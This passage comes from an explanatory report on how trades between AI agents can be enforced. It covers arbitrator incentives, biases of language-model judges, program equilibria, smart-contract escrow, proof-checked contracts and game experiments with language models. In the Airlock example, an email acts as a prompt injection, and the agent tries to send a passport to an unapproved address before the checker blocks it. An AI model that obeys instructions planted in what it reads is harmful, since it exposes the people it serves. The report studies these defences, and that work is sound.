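Egan and colleagues then built a model of the arbitrators' incentives. Arbitrators are paid only if the parties choose them, and only the firms can tell how each one usually rules. Arbitrators therefore compete to be acceptable to firms, and the whole pool shifts in the firms' favor even if every arbitrator began with unbiased views. They estimate that awards would be $60,000 higher on average if neither party had a say in the selection. About 60% of the difference comes from the firms' skill at striking names and 40% from the shift in the pool. Even a well-informed customer can't avoid the effect of that shift, because it applies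 to every arbitrator they could choose.

In this model, doubling the arbitrators' pay would reduce the average award by $45,000, because arbitrators lose that income if they displease the firms. In Strausz's model, a high price instead keeps a certifier honest, because the certifier loses its income when buyers discover a lie.

Both forces can be put into the trade example. Suppose one operator's sellers supply a share s of the enforcer's future fees, and the operator will take them elsewhere after an adverse verdict. An honest verdict against a seller then costs the enforcer s × 9φ. A sold verdict brings in 2 but puts r × 9φ at risk. The enforcer stays honest only if

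(r − s) × 9φ ≥ 2.

If the operator supplies a quarter of the fees, the required fee doubles from 0.44 to 0.89. If it supplies half or more, no fee is high enough, because each increase adds at least as much to what the operator can withdraw as to what the enforcer would lose if exposed. One operator could easily supply half the fees in a market where a few companies run most of the agents.

Random assignment removes s, since the operator no longer decides where its cases go. It also matters who draws up the pool. *When AI Agents Transact, What Happens Next?*, from AAA-ICDR, which itself sells arbitration, presents a paper that urges the companies building commerce between agents to help design the legal infrastructure for it. Those companies know the technology, but many would also be repeat parties to the disputes.

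### Judges that share a model with a party

A language model that judges a trade may favour one side even though it has no fees or reappointment to gain. Researchers have measured this bias mainly by having models grade their own answers and those of other models.

Self-preference varies considerably between models. On Arena Hard, a benchmark for chatbots, *UDA* (2025) found that some models rated their own answers up to 90% higher than other judges did, while others rated theirs up to 38% lower. A high rating may be deserved, so *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares the score a model gives its own answer with a trusted "gold" judgement of the same answer and counts only the difference as bias.

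Hiding the author's name doesn't reliably stop a model from favouring its own writing when it acts as a judge. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) describes earlier evidence that models better at recognising their own writing also favour it more. Revealing the name doesn't reliably help either. *UDA* reports that large models favour themselves less when they see real names, but small models favour themselves more. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that labelling an answer as the judge's own or as another's can bias the verdict in either direction.

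Shared mistakes may be a bigger problem for enforcement than favouritism, because they can mislead even an impartial enforcer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) used some models to mark the answers of others. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company or family, because a judge that makes the same mistake as a model marks its wrong answer as correct.

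In the trade example, suppose a seller sends whatever its model produces without checking it, and the judge runs on the same model. If the judge overlooks the errors it would have made itself, p might fall from 0.6 to 0.4 for this seller. With a fine of 2, cheating then costs the seller only 0.6 more in expected fines than performing, which is less than it gains by cheating, so the fine would have to rise to 3.33 to deter it. The judge fails to deter this seller at the original fine even though it passes the usual test of independence, since its payoff doesn't depend on the verdict.

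A panel of different models helps less than its size suggests. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges, which made them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. The standard formula for n equally correlated judges, n/(1 + 0.21(n−1)), gives the same figure and never exceeds 4.8, no matter how many judges are added. In up to 28% of the paper's comparisons, one system looked significantly better only because the analysis had ignored the shared errors.

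Different kinds of judges can still make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, a cheaper and faster type of judge, and found that they tended to go wrong in the same places, even with the vendors' more advanced versions. One possible cause is that both read the scope of a statement, or a word like "not", too literally. The results don't separate this from other explanations, such as similar training, but overly literal reading would matter for contracts, which are full of exceptions and exclusions.

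Judges also react to how a case is presented. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) reviews studies in which changing the order of two answers changed the verdict, and others in which judges preferred longer answers. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* lists the emotional tone of an answer as another influence. An enforcer can catch order effects by running each comparison in both orders. Length and tone are harder to deal with, because a seller can choose them to suit the judge.

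Most of this evidence comes from grading answers and essays, so the size of the bias in commercial disputes is uncertain. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to measure the judges' accuracy and identify the mistakes they share. Rahman's planted cases would provide such a set, as long as the right answers did not come from the judges' own model.

### Six separate requirements

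Gujarat's licensed auditors were technically qualified but depended for their pay on the plants they audited. A language model acting as an enforcer may have no income at stake and still make the same mistakes as a seller. Parties that want a neutral enforcer therefore have to check separately that it is qualified, that its pay doesn't depend on those it judges, and that it doesn't share their mistakes.

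| Requirement | What the parties should check | An enforcer that fails on this point |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | Neither party can influence whether the enforcer gets further cases | An arbitrator whom a large seller can strike from every list |
| Payment | The fee is the same whatever the verdict, and the profit in it outweighs a bribe | A judge on a flat fee that barely covers costs |
| Information | The gap between p and q is wide enough for an affordable fine to deter cheating | An honest judge who can't tell careful work from padding |
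| Exposure of errors | Someone else re-checks a random sample, and agents can safely report demands for money | A well-paid auditor whose readings nobody repeats |
| No gain from breach | Fines and confiscated deposits go to somebody else | A judge who keeps the fines |
| No shared origin | The enforcer and whoever re-checks it use a different model and operator from either party | A copy of the seller's own model |

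An enforcer with a separate origin may be less well informed, because the model best able to assess a specialised analysis may be the one that wrote it. An outsider that recognised only half of all breaches, with q still at 0.1, would need a fine of 2.5 and a fee of 0.56. Each agent would then net 1.47 per trade instead of 1.58. Under these assumptions, avoiding a judge that overlooks one seller's mistakes would be worth the loss of 0.11 per trade.

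## Commitments carried out by software

Anyone who hires a neutral enforcer has to pay it enough to refuse bribes. Two software agents may be able to avoid that expense, because each can hand its decision to a program that the other reads before they trade.

### Programs that read each other

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) starts from the fact that a computer can both run a program and read it as a file. Suppose the seller and the buyer in the trade example each submit a program to a shared computer instead of acting directly. Both submit the same program, which performs if the other program is identical to it and cheats otherwise.

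The two texts match, so both agents perform and each gets 2. If the seller submits anything else, the texts differ and the buyer's program cheats, so the seller gets at most 1. Neither agent can gain by changing its program, so both perform in a single trade between strangers, whatever their δ.

Comparing texts is also guaranteed to finish. If each program instead tried to work out what the other would do before deciding, the two could wait for each other forever.

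One text can cover the different jobs of the seller and the buyer, because what each program does can depend on which player it acts for. Tennenholtz uses this to prove a folk theorem. In a larger group, the shared text lists what each player should do and how the others should respond if one player submits a different text. The players can reach any combination of payoffs that they could get by choosing their actions independently, as long as each player gets at least what it could secure if the others tried to minimize its payoff. In the trade example that minimum is 1. Repeated trade gives a similar result, but only if the agents are patient and will meet again.

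The rule doesn't guarantee a good outcome. If both agents submit "always cheat", neither can gain by switching, so this is an equilibrium too.

*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) traces the idea to the 1980s and calls it brittle. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, point out that if somebody from another community writes a slightly different version, the two versions will cheat each other. A single extra space would be enough. The operators therefore have to agree on the exact text beforehand, much as they would with a written contract.

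### Programs that tolerate differences

In 2014, Barász and colleagues proposed programs that look for proofs instead of matching text. Each program performs only if it can prove that the other will perform. Two such programs can both perform, even though each depends on the other, because of a result in mathematical logic called Löb's theorem. According to the theorem, any sufficiently strong proof system that can prove "if there is a proof of X, then X is true" can also prove X.

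Let X be the statement that both programs perform. If there were a proof of X, each program would find it and perform, so X would be true. The proof system can prove this implication from the two programs' code, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove X. Both programs find that proof and perform, even if their code differs in spacing or variable names. Against an agent that always cheats, no such proof exists, so the program cheats too.

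Cooper and colleagues say that, in practice, it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the other program's output if that program is a large neural network.

*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) describes a program that runs the other agent's program instead of relying on proofs. With a small probability ε, it performs without running the other program. Otherwise, it simulates the other program and copies its action. If both agents use this program, each simulation may start another, but eventually one performs without simulating further. Each enclosing simulation then copies that action, so both agents perform. At ε = 0.1, this takes nine nested simulations on average.

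An agent that always cheats against this program gets 3 one time in ten and 1 otherwise, an average of 1.2, compared with 2 for performing. The agent's program can't perform in simulations and cheat in the real trade, because it receives the same input in both. In the trade example, performing is the best reply as long as ε is at most 1/2.

Oesterheld compares his program to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. The simulations serve as imaginary earlier rounds, and 1−ε has the same role as δ. The threshold is therefore 1/2, as it was for two agents trading every week.

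*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* shows that the simulating program and the proof-seeking ones also cooperate with each other. Two operators could therefore trade even if they chose different methods without coordinating.

Simulation is harder with three agents. A program that simulates both of the others starts 1.8 new simulations on average at ε = 0.1, and each of those does the same, so the process may never end. Simulating only one of the others, chosen at random, doesn't always work either. In one of Cooper and colleagues' games, one agent has to punish whichever of the other two cheats. If it simulates one of them and sees that agent cheat, it can't tell whether the agent cheated first or was retaliating against the third.

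Cooper and colleagues solve this with a sequence of random numbers that all the programs can see. The sequence fixes the number of imaginary rounds, and each program simulates everyone in every earlier round. The process therefore ends and shows who cheated first. With shared random numbers, the programs can reach any feasible payoffs that give each player more than its minimum. Cooper and colleagues prove that no simulation-based method can match Tennenholtz's full range of payoffs without shared random numbers.

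All these programs need access to the other side's code, even if they only run it. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024) studies players that instead observe each other's behaviour in simulations they run together.

### Commitments that depend on other commitments

When two parties each promise to respond to what the other does, their promises can be impossible to keep together. Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, in *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency*, imagine two shops that both advertise televisions at $500 and promise to undercut any competitor's price by $50. No pair of prices satisfies both advertisements, since each price would have to be $50 below the other. If two agents instead promise to match each other's behavior, more than one outcome satisfies both promises, since both agents could do their part or both could cheat.

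Kalai and colleagues remove the contradiction by making each commitment depend on the other side's commitment instead of its final action. A shop could advertise a price together with a rule that responds to the competitor's advertised price. Every pair of advertisements then leads to exactly one pair of final prices.

In their divorce example, each spouse can hire a flexible or a tough lawyer. A tough lawyer always fights. A flexible lawyer cooperates with another flexible lawyer but fights a tough one. Hiring a flexible lawyer is the best choice whatever the other spouse does, so both spouses hire one and the couple settles. Knowing a lawyer's type serves the same purpose as matching the text in Tennenholtz's program, so neither side has to read the other's instructions.

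The commitment folk theorem shows that two players can reach any average payoffs that give each at least the minimum it can guarantee itself, including averages that need a joint lottery. Suppose two agents can enter a market that is worth 10 to a single entrant. If both enter, each gets 1, and an agent that stays out gets 0. Under Tennenholtz's theorem, where the programs randomise independently, the best equal payoff is about 2.78 each. A fair joint lottery over who enters would give each an average of 5.

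To hold the draw, each agent submits the plan and a random number between 0 and 1, without seeing the other's number. The commitment device adds the two numbers and drops the whole-number part, so 0.7 and 0.6 give 0.3. If the result is below 0.5, the first agent enters, and otherwise the second does. Neither agent can bias the draw as long as the other's number is random. If the plans don't match, both agents enter, which limits each to a payoff of 1.

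The commitments are voluntary because either agent can ignore the devices and play the game directly. Kalai and colleagues admit that the agents still need substantial coordination, since they get more than the minimum only if they submit the same plan. Their theorem covers only two players who know each other's payoffs.

### Promises of payment

An agent could commit to paying another agent for performing, instead of committing to an action itself. *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms* (Jackson and Wilkie, 2000) studies players who make such binding offers before a game, with payments that depend on what each player does. These offers don't always lead to an efficient outcome, even when everyone knows all the payoffs and contracting is free.

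The trade example is a borderline case. If each agent promises to pay the other 1 for performing, neither gains by cheating, and neither can do better with a different promise. If cheating an honest partner yielded 3.5 instead of 3, promises of 1.5 each would make both agents willing to perform, but the seller could do better by changing its promise.

Suppose only the seller makes a promise, to pay the buyer 1.1 for performing, and then cheats. The buyer still performs, since it gets 1.1 by performing and 1 by cheating, and the seller ends with 3.5 − 1.1 = 2.4. A promise from the buyer doesn't prevent this, because the seller can also promise to hand back whatever the buyer pays it. The buyer can do the same to the seller, so each agent can secure 2.4 against any fixed promise by the other. Giving both agents that much would take 4.8, but the trade never yields more than 4 in total. One of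 them therefore always has a reason to change its promise, and mutual performance isn't stable.

Charness, Frechette and Qin (2005), who tested promises of payment in an experiment, cite a 1997 proof by Ziss that the efficient outcome cannot be achieved in certain prisoner's dilemmas.

A promise of payment fails here because it can't respond when the other side changes its own promise. Tennenholtz's program and the flexible lawyer can respond, so if an agent changes its commitment, its partner immediately cheats.

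### Is the program shown the program that runs?

The seller could show the buyer the matching program but run "always cheat", which would get the seller 3 and leave the buyer with 0. Everything so far assumes that something prevents this. Tennenholtz puts both programs on one shared computer, Kalai and colleagues assume that each lawyer knows the other's type, and Jackson and Wilkie make the offers binding.

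Somebody must also make sure that the selected actions take place. Tennenholtz notes that the computer running the programs doesn't necessarily have the authority to carry out the actions they select. For example, if a program selects careful work by the seller, the seller still has to do that work.

An agent might try to make only its trading module readable. Leskelä doubts this would be enough, because the rest of a capable agent could still use a trustworthy module to cheat. She thinks early AI systems may be poor at making credible commitments, but later ones may redesign themselves to be more transparent if that brings them more trade.

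A smart contract, a program on a blockchain that holds and moves digital money, provides part of the guarantee today. Many computers run the same public code and compare the results, so no single party can secretly replace the code. But the program controls only the money it holds.

### Escrow with two deposits

In the trade example, the payment costs the buyer 1 and is worth 2 to the seller. Suppose the buyer locks this payment in a smart contract and each agent adds a deposit of 0.5. The simplest version has no judge. If the buyer confirms that the analysis is good, the program pays the seller and returns both deposits. If the buyer refuses, the program destroys the payment and both deposits.

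The buyer does better by confirming whether the analysis is good or bad. If it is good, the buyer gets 2 by confirming and 1.5 by refusing. If it is bad, the buyer gets 0 and −0.5 respectively. The seller can predict this, so it sends a bad analysis and gets 3. The buyer's threat to refuse is not credible because of its deposit. Without that deposit, the buyer would lose the same amount whatever it reported, as in the earlier contracts that burned money, and would have no reason to lie.

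The two deposits work better if the program can call a reporter:

1. The buyer locks its payment and 0.5, and the seller locks 0.5.
2. The seller delivers the analysis.
3. If the buyer doesn't complain before a deadline, the program pays the seller and returns both deposits.
4. If the buyer complains, the reporter judges the analysis. The winner gets the payment and its own deposit back, and the loser's deposit pays the reporter's fee of 0.5.

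Suppose the reporter recognises a bad analysis with probability p = 0.6 and wrongly condemns a good one with probability q = 0.1, as in the earlier examples. The average payoffs are:

| | Buyer doesn't complain | Buyer complains |
|---|---|---|
| Careful analysis | 2 each | seller 1.75, buyer 1.65 |
| Bad analysis | seller 3, buyer 0 | seller 1.5, buyer 0.4 |

The buyer does better by complaining about a bad analysis and accepting a careful one. A seller that expects this gets 2 for careful work and 1.5 for bad work, so it works carefully. Both agents get 2, and nobody pays the reporter. The reporter can be quite inaccurate. With these deposits, the arrangement works if the reporter catches at least 40% of the bad analyses and wrongly condemns at most a third of the good ones.

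The buyer's deposit must be large enough to discourage false complaints, but not so large that the buyer accepts bad work. With this reporter, any amount between about 0.11 and 1.5 would work. The deadline also protects the seller from a buyer that goes silent, but an honest buyer whose machine crashes would have to pay even for a bad analysis.

### Who tells the program what happened

The smart contract cannot check whether the analysis is good, so it pays out whenever the reporter says it is, even if the report is false. Blockchain developers call a source of outside facts an oracle, and they call the difficulty of trusting it the oracle problem.

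Cryptography solves only part of the problem. Ciliberto and colleagues note that authenticated data can establish which source supplied a fact and how a system processed it, but interpreting the data still depends on what the source represents. For example, a signed rating proves that a particular judge gave a hotel 8 out of 10, but it doesn't prove that the hotel is good.

One way to avoid relying on a single reporter is to draw a jury from holders of a digital token. In a simple version, three jurors vote, and each earns 0.2 for voting with the majority and loses 0.2 for voting against it. A juror who expects the others to see the case the same way and vote honestly will vote honestly too. But the scheme rewards agreement, so jurors who expect each other to favour sellers will all favour sellers.

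Jurors may vote against their own evidence even if they expect the others to be honest. Suppose a fifth of complaints are justified, and each of three jurors gets a reading that indicates a breach 60% of the time when there is one (p = 0.6) and 10% of the time when there isn't (q = 0.1). A juror whose reading indicates a breach should think a breach 60% likely. Yet it has a 58% chance of being in the majority if it votes "breach" and a 78% chance if it votes "no breach", because even when there is a breach, each of the other jurors misses it 40% of the time.

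A seller can also bribe the jury without spending anything. It promises 0.5 to any juror that votes for it, payable only if it loses the case. The table shows what a juror gets with this promise in place:

| The other two jurors | Vote for the buyer | Vote for the seller |
|---|---|---|
| both vote for the buyer | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| disagree | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| both vote for the seller | −0.2 | 0.2 |

Voting for the seller is never worse for a juror, and is better whenever the other two agree. If all three reason this way, the seller wins and owes nothing. Jurors would have little reason to trust a cheating seller's promise, but the seller can make it credible the same way the trade was made credible, by putting it in a smart contract. The seller needs to deposit only 0.5, enough to pay one juror, because if it loses, at most one of the three voted for it. The bribe fails if jurors vote in secret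 and can't prove afterwards how they voted.

An attacker can also try to control a jury by buying tokens. Someone who holds 30% of the tokens has a 22% chance of controlling a randomly drawn jury of three and an 8% chance of controlling a jury of eleven. Larger juries are safer, but each extra juror adds to the cost of a dispute.

An escrow program can instead name a single evaluator, an account whose message decides whether the money goes to the seller or back to the buyer. This is faster and cheaper than a jury, but the outcome depends on who controls the account. If the buyer controls it, the seller's counterparty is again the judge. If a program that runs a fixed test controls it, the seller will work to pass the test. If a language model controls it, the model may make the same mistakes as the seller.

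*AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) proposes splitting these powers in an economy of AI agents on a public blockchain. The agents write the rules for particular tasks, including budgets, deadlines and quality thresholds, as smart contracts. The people behind the agents set the rules for evaluation, such as minimum deposits and how quickly reputations change. Agents must record their work before anyone evaluates it, so they can't invent the record afterwards. Software can freeze suspicious work without waiting for a person.

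AgentCity still relies on agents with special roles, called "clerks". One clerk turns what the others have agreed into code, and could change the meaning of an agreement in doing so. Clerks can't vote or hold deposits, and the humans can review their actions. The system still depends on trusting the clerks, however, and Ruan and Zhang leave reducing that dependence to later work. The public record shows which services handled which task but not what happened inside them, a limit that matters for the market analysis.

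### Proof-carrying contracts

Ciliberto and colleagues try to reduce the amount that anyone has to report or judge after the event. Their Proof-Carrying Contracts check each action before it happens. The travel contract between the family and the agency, which covers a three-night trip and a visa, works as follows:

1. The parties write clauses that must hold at every moment. The agent may commit at most 2,000 euros including fees, may send the passport only to the designated consulate, and may book only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7.
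2. They also write a goal, which is confirmed bookings for all three nights and a granted visa, and a deadline of 30 days.
3. They fix the AI model and prompt that will serve as the hotel expert, so that neither side can change it later.
4. Both sides check the software that will enforce the contract, called the Airlock. They use remote attestation, in which secure hardware certifies exactly which program is running. Anyone can host the Airlock, because the parties check what runs and not who runs it.
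5. The Airlock takes custody of the passport and the agency's fee of 300 euros. The agent works inside it and can reach the outside world only through tools that the contract lists.
6. Each time the agent wants to use a tool, a small checking program examines its proof that the action respects the clauses. If the proof fails, the agent gets an error message and can revise its request.
7. When the agent proves that it has reached the goal, the Airlock pays the agency without asking the family. If the consulate refuses the visa or the deadline arrives first, the Airlock refunds the fee.

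The Airlock itself writes the statement that the agent has to prove, so the agent can't prove something easier instead. Each tool comes with a model that describes everything that might happen while it runs. Let v be what the agent can see, C the clauses and D the tool's model. The central part of the statement is that for all situations s and s′,

if s looks like v, s satisfies C, and D allows s to become s′, then s′ satisfies C.

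The action must therefore be safe from start to finish in every situation the agent can't rule out. Once the agent has committed 900 euros, it can prove that a booking capped at 1,000 is safe, because the total can't exceed 1,900. It can't prove this for a booking capped at 1,200, even if the hotel would probably charge less.

The agent must find the proof, which is harder than checking it, and the Airlock only checks it. Since the world may change while the agent is searching, each request states how many of the Airlock's routine checks may take place before the action starts. The proof must cover any changes that the models allow in that time.

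In the example session, an email tells the agent to send the passport to an unapproved address. The agent tries to comply, and the Airlock rejects the request without having to recognise the email as an attack. The agent also asks the expert to reconsider a rating of 5 and gets the recorded 5 again, so it can't get a better rating by asking repeatedly. When the agent claims its fee while the visa is still pending, the Airlock rejects the claim.

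Automatic payment protects the agency from a client who receives the trip and then refuses to approve it, because payment doesn't require the client's approval. The two-deposit escrow gives the seller similar protection, but only if the reporter is accurate enough to make false complaints unprofitable. A buyer of market analysis would benefit less from the Airlock, because it can't look up whether an analysis is good. The goal would have to be a favourable verdict from an expert, and whether careful work is profitable would again depend on the expert's p and q.

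The guarantee is a mathematical theorem that holds for any agent, however hostile, but only under assumptions that the parties have to check:

| What the parties must trust | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| The checking program and the Airlock | The program accepts a false proof, or the Airlock runs an action other than the one it checked |
| The tool models | A payment service adds a fee that its model didn't allow for |
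| The agent's isolation | The agent has another way into the mailbox and changes messages directly |
| The records | The record lists a room as booked after the hotel has cancelled it |
| The wording of the contract | The contract requires a flight and a hotel but not matching dates |
| The expert | A hotel writes its description to please the model |

Ciliberto and colleagues ask the parties to go through these assumptions before signing. For each one, the parties can supply a proof, name someone who will answer for it, take precautions such as monitoring, or accept the risk. A less obvious risk on the list is that if the agent's model runs on an outside company's servers, that company sees every document the agent reads, even if the Airlock checks every action.

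Safety doesn't ensure that the agent finishes the job. The agent may fail to find a proof in time, or the tool models may be so conservative that the agent can't prove a harmless action safe. Ciliberto and colleagues have written software and machine-checked proofs, but they leave for future evaluation whether agents can do useful work this way with acceptable overhead. The paper covers one agent under one contract and leaves chains of subcontracts and agents that share resources to a second paper.

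### What courts and arbitrators still do

Suppose the hotel with a rating of 8 turns out to be a building site. The clauses held, the agent proved its goal, and the Airlock paid the agency 300 euros. The family might argue that "rated at least 7" meant a habitable hotel, and the agency might reply that both sides agreed to accept the expert's verdict. The Airlock can't settle this because it has only the formal version of the contract. A court or arbitrator can look at what the parties said to each other and what they were trying to achieve.

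Someone also has to correct mistakes. If a faulty report releases the fee and the agency withdraws the money, the program has nothing left to return. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest that contracts could include automatic remedies for recorded failures, such as a refund from reserved funds when a payment doesn't match the bank's statement. But an automatic remedy also needs a correct model, and it can't repair a failure that the records don't show. A court can hear other evidence and order repayment from money that the program never held.

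The order has to be against a person or a company. The family would so claim against the agency that runs the agent, and the agency might then have a claim against the supplier of the faulty tool. The list of who answers for each assumption could serve as evidence. In AgentCity, every agent has an ownership record that leads to a responsible human, who bears the sanctions for what the agent does. Such a record is useful only if the person is real, has something to lose and is within reach of a court. The record would also make it harder for an operator to escape a judgment by renaming its agent.

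Courts can also refuse to enforce an agreement that harms other people. An Airlock would carry out a price-fixing agreement between two sellers as reliably as it would carry out a holiday booking, and the sellers would no longer need the price wars that held Green and Porter's cartel together. Ciliberto and colleagues acknowledge that credible commitments can support harmful coordination and make threats more believable. They suggest requiring approval or disclosure before certain contracts can use an Airlock. An authority outside the contract would have to decide which contracts this applies to.

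## Experiments with AI agents under different enforcement arrangements

The theory so far concerns agents that reason correctly and care only about their own payoffs. Language models may do neither, so researchers have started to test enforcement arrangements on them. In the main experiments, each model plays games for points or simulated profit, with instructions to maximise its own total.

### Four games with and without enforcement

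Tewolde and colleagues tested six models in four games for the CoopEval benchmark. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, with and without reasoning before answering.

One game has the same payoffs as the trade example, and another is the three-agent pool described earlier. In the third, two players each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, both receive that price. Otherwise, the player who named the lower price receives that price plus 2, and the other receives it minus 2. The pair does best if both name 5, but each gains by undercutting the other, all the way down to 2. In the fourth game, an investor decides whether to trust a partner with its money while the partner decides whether to share the proceeds. If the investor invests and the partner shares, each gets 10. If the partner keeps everything, the investor gets 0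 and the partner gets 20. An investor that expects this won't invest, and each then gets 4.

The models played these games once with no enforcement and then under several arrangements. Under repetition, the same players had an 80% chance of meeting again after each round. Under reputation, they changed partners every round and saw each new partner's last three rounds. In a second version, they also saw the records of that partner's earlier partners. Under mediation, they could let a mediator choose for them, and under contracts, they could agree on payments that depended on what each player did. The models designed the mediators and contracts themselves and voted on which to use.

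Tewolde and colleagues prove that all the main arrangements can support cooperation among rational players. Their result for mediators, described earlier, also holds for contracts and, if another round is likely enough, for repetition and the fuller version of reputation. The proof relies on the threat that everyone will return to the bad equilibrium if anyone departs from the plan. But other equilibria remain, including one in which everyone cheats throughout.

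The results differed much more than the theorem might suggest. In the table, 0 means that everyone cheats and 1 means that everyone cooperates.

| Arrangement | Share of the possible gain | Share after selection for payoff |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, including earlier partners' records | 0.23 | – |
| Reputation, partner's own record only | 0.32 | – |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
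| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

In the trade example, a share of 0.07 would mean an average payoff of 1.07, and 0.80 would mean 1.80. The figures average four quite different games and have wide margins of error. Repetition scored 0.59 ± 0.14 and mediation 0.70 ± 0.08, so their order is uncertain.

Reputation did badly because the models didn't reward good records. Impatience can't explain the result, since an 80% chance of another round is enough to sustain cooperation in all four games. The models cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the last round than with one that had no history. When a partner had cheated in the last round, they cheated it 80 to 100% of the time. Knowing whom the partner had cheated lowered cooperation, even though it should help a model distinguish a justified punishment from an unprovoked breach. Longer records also lowered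 cooperation, which suggests that the models had trouble using a complicated history.

Mediation scored lower than contracts largely because GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate. In some cases GPT-4o identified delegating as its best choice but then chose at random to stay unpredictable. It captured only 0.24 of the possible gain under mediation, compared with at least 0.76 for GPT-5.2, Claude and both versions of Gemini. A good contract required less reasoning because its payments made cooperation the best choice whatever the other players did. In the pool game, 94% of the proposed contracts had such payments.

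Average scores under contracts varied widely between models. The non-reasoning version of Gemini scored 1.14, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated without payments, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.56. Contracts can move money between players, so a contract can secure cooperation and still give one side a poor deal. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes overly nice.

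Researchers had studied similar contracts before using language models to negotiate them. Haupt and colleagues (2024) studied contracts in reinforcement learning, where agents learn by trial and error which actions bring rewards. Their contracts transferred rewards between agents depending on what they did. According to Tewolde and colleagues, some versions of these contracts can rule out every wasteful equilibrium but may divide the gains very unequally. Language models can write the terms themselves, but agents in this earlier work bargained only over a number in a contract whose form the researchers had fixed, as *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) points out.

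### Why selection raises the figures to nearly 1

For the last column of the table, Tewolde and colleagues imagine that users gradually switch to whichever models earn more. All six models start with equal shares of the population. Over 1,000 steps, the models that score above average gain share and the others lose it. The models themselves do not learn or change their behaviour.

The trade example shows why this helps once a mediator is available. Suppose half the agents always delegate and half always cheat directly. A delegating agent gets 2 when it meets another delegating agent and 1 when it meets a cheat, so it averages 1.5. A cheat always gets 1, because the mediator cheats it in return. If each group grows in proportion to its payoff, the delegating agents increase from 50% of the population to 60%, then 71%, and eventually almost all of it. The average payoff rises from 1.25 to 2,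 so the share of the possible gain rises from 0.25 to 1.

Without a mediator, selection favors cheating. If half the agents always perform and half always cheat, the performers earn an average payoff of 1 and the cheats earn 2. After one step only a third of the agents still perform, and soon almost none do. This is why the figure with no enforcement fell from 0.07 to 0.02.

A figure near 1 therefore reflects a population that has mostly stopped using the models that handled the arrangement badly. It is a reasonable guide to a market where owners can compare earnings and change models easily. An agent that has to trade with whatever model it meets should expect results closer to those in the first column. The selection was also limited to six existing models, none built to exploit a mediator.

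No such figure exists for reputation, because calculating it requires a score for each combination of models playing together, and under reputation the partners change every round.

### A market with cheats

Ng and Shen (2026), in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, simulated a market instead of a single game. Its 18 traders all run on the language model DeepSeek-V3. Each trader makes one of three goods. Every unit it makes lowers its payoff by 1, and every unit it consumes of the other two goods raises its payoff by 3. There is no money, and goods spoil, so the traders have to keep swapping with their seven to nine neighbours. A trader that receives an offer can accept it, refuse it, or take the goods and send nothing back.

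The market runs for 200 rounds. From round 51 on, Ng and Shen add cheats, simple programs that never deliver, and by round 151 there are 16 of them. The table gives the average utility of the original 18 traders under eight conditions.

| Added to communication | Rounds 1–50 (no cheats) | Rounds 151–200 (16 cheats) | All 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mediator that carries out swaps | 359 | 407 | 1556 |
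| Traders can change neighbours | 339 | 336 | 1352 |
| Regulator that fines and suspends | 318 | 319 | 1288 |
| Nothing | 318 | 283 | 1209 |
| Contracts with a fixed penalty | 271 | 287 | 1130 |
| Published reputation scores | 283 | 256 | 1105 |
| Complaints to a judge | 206 | 189 | 852 |
| Sanctions paid for by traders | 189 | 160 | 685 |

The communication-only condition already allows a good deal of enforcement, because the traders deal with the same neighbours for 200 rounds, remember who cheated them, and can warn everyone publicly. The other conditions therefore measure what each arrangement adds to retaliation by individual traders and the community.

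Ng and Shen conclude that preventing a breach works better than punishing it, and that an arrangement should be easy to use. Delegating to the mediator takes one action, while a contract must be proposed, reviewed and signed. The mediator's lead over communication alone grew from 13% before the cheats arrived to 44% at the end, which is consistent with the mediator protecting the traders.

Ng and Shen ran each condition only once and used a single model. In a later test of the mediator, they replaced the simple cheats with saboteurs that also ran on DeepSeek-V3. With the first version of these saboteurs, the traders' score rose 14%, to 1773. Ng and Shen suggest that the saboteurs unintentionally gave the traders more opportunities to trade, but the increase could also be due to chance. If single runs can differ this much by chance, the 7% gap between contracts and communication alone means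 little. The mediator's 29% lead is harder to attribute to chance, but it is also based on only one run per condition.

Ng and Shen's explanation for the two lowest scores is incomplete. They argue that traders left sanctioning to others (second-order free riding) and that fees discouraged them from complaining to the judge. But traders that ignored these options would have been in the same position as with communication alone, and should have scored about 318 in the first 50 rounds, before any cheats arrived. They scored 189 and 206. Either they used the sanctions and complaints and lost a lot by doing so, or the risk of punishment put them off trading. A sanction destroys value on both sides, since the punisher spends 1 and the target loses 3. The judge's terms don't look prohibitive, because a victim with a good case paid 1 to complain and received 3.

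Ng and Shen based the sanctions on a 2025 study by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, in which language models contributed to a common pool and could pay to punish each other. By Ng and Shen's account, ordinary models contributed 69 to 94% (either of the time or of the most they could give), while models trained to reason contributed only 27 to 63% and explicitly reasoned their way to free-riding. The difference may have faded in newer models, since Tewolde and colleagues found that without enforcement, models that answered without reasoning cheated as consistently as those that reasoned. They speculate that developers now train both kinds on examples of reasoning.

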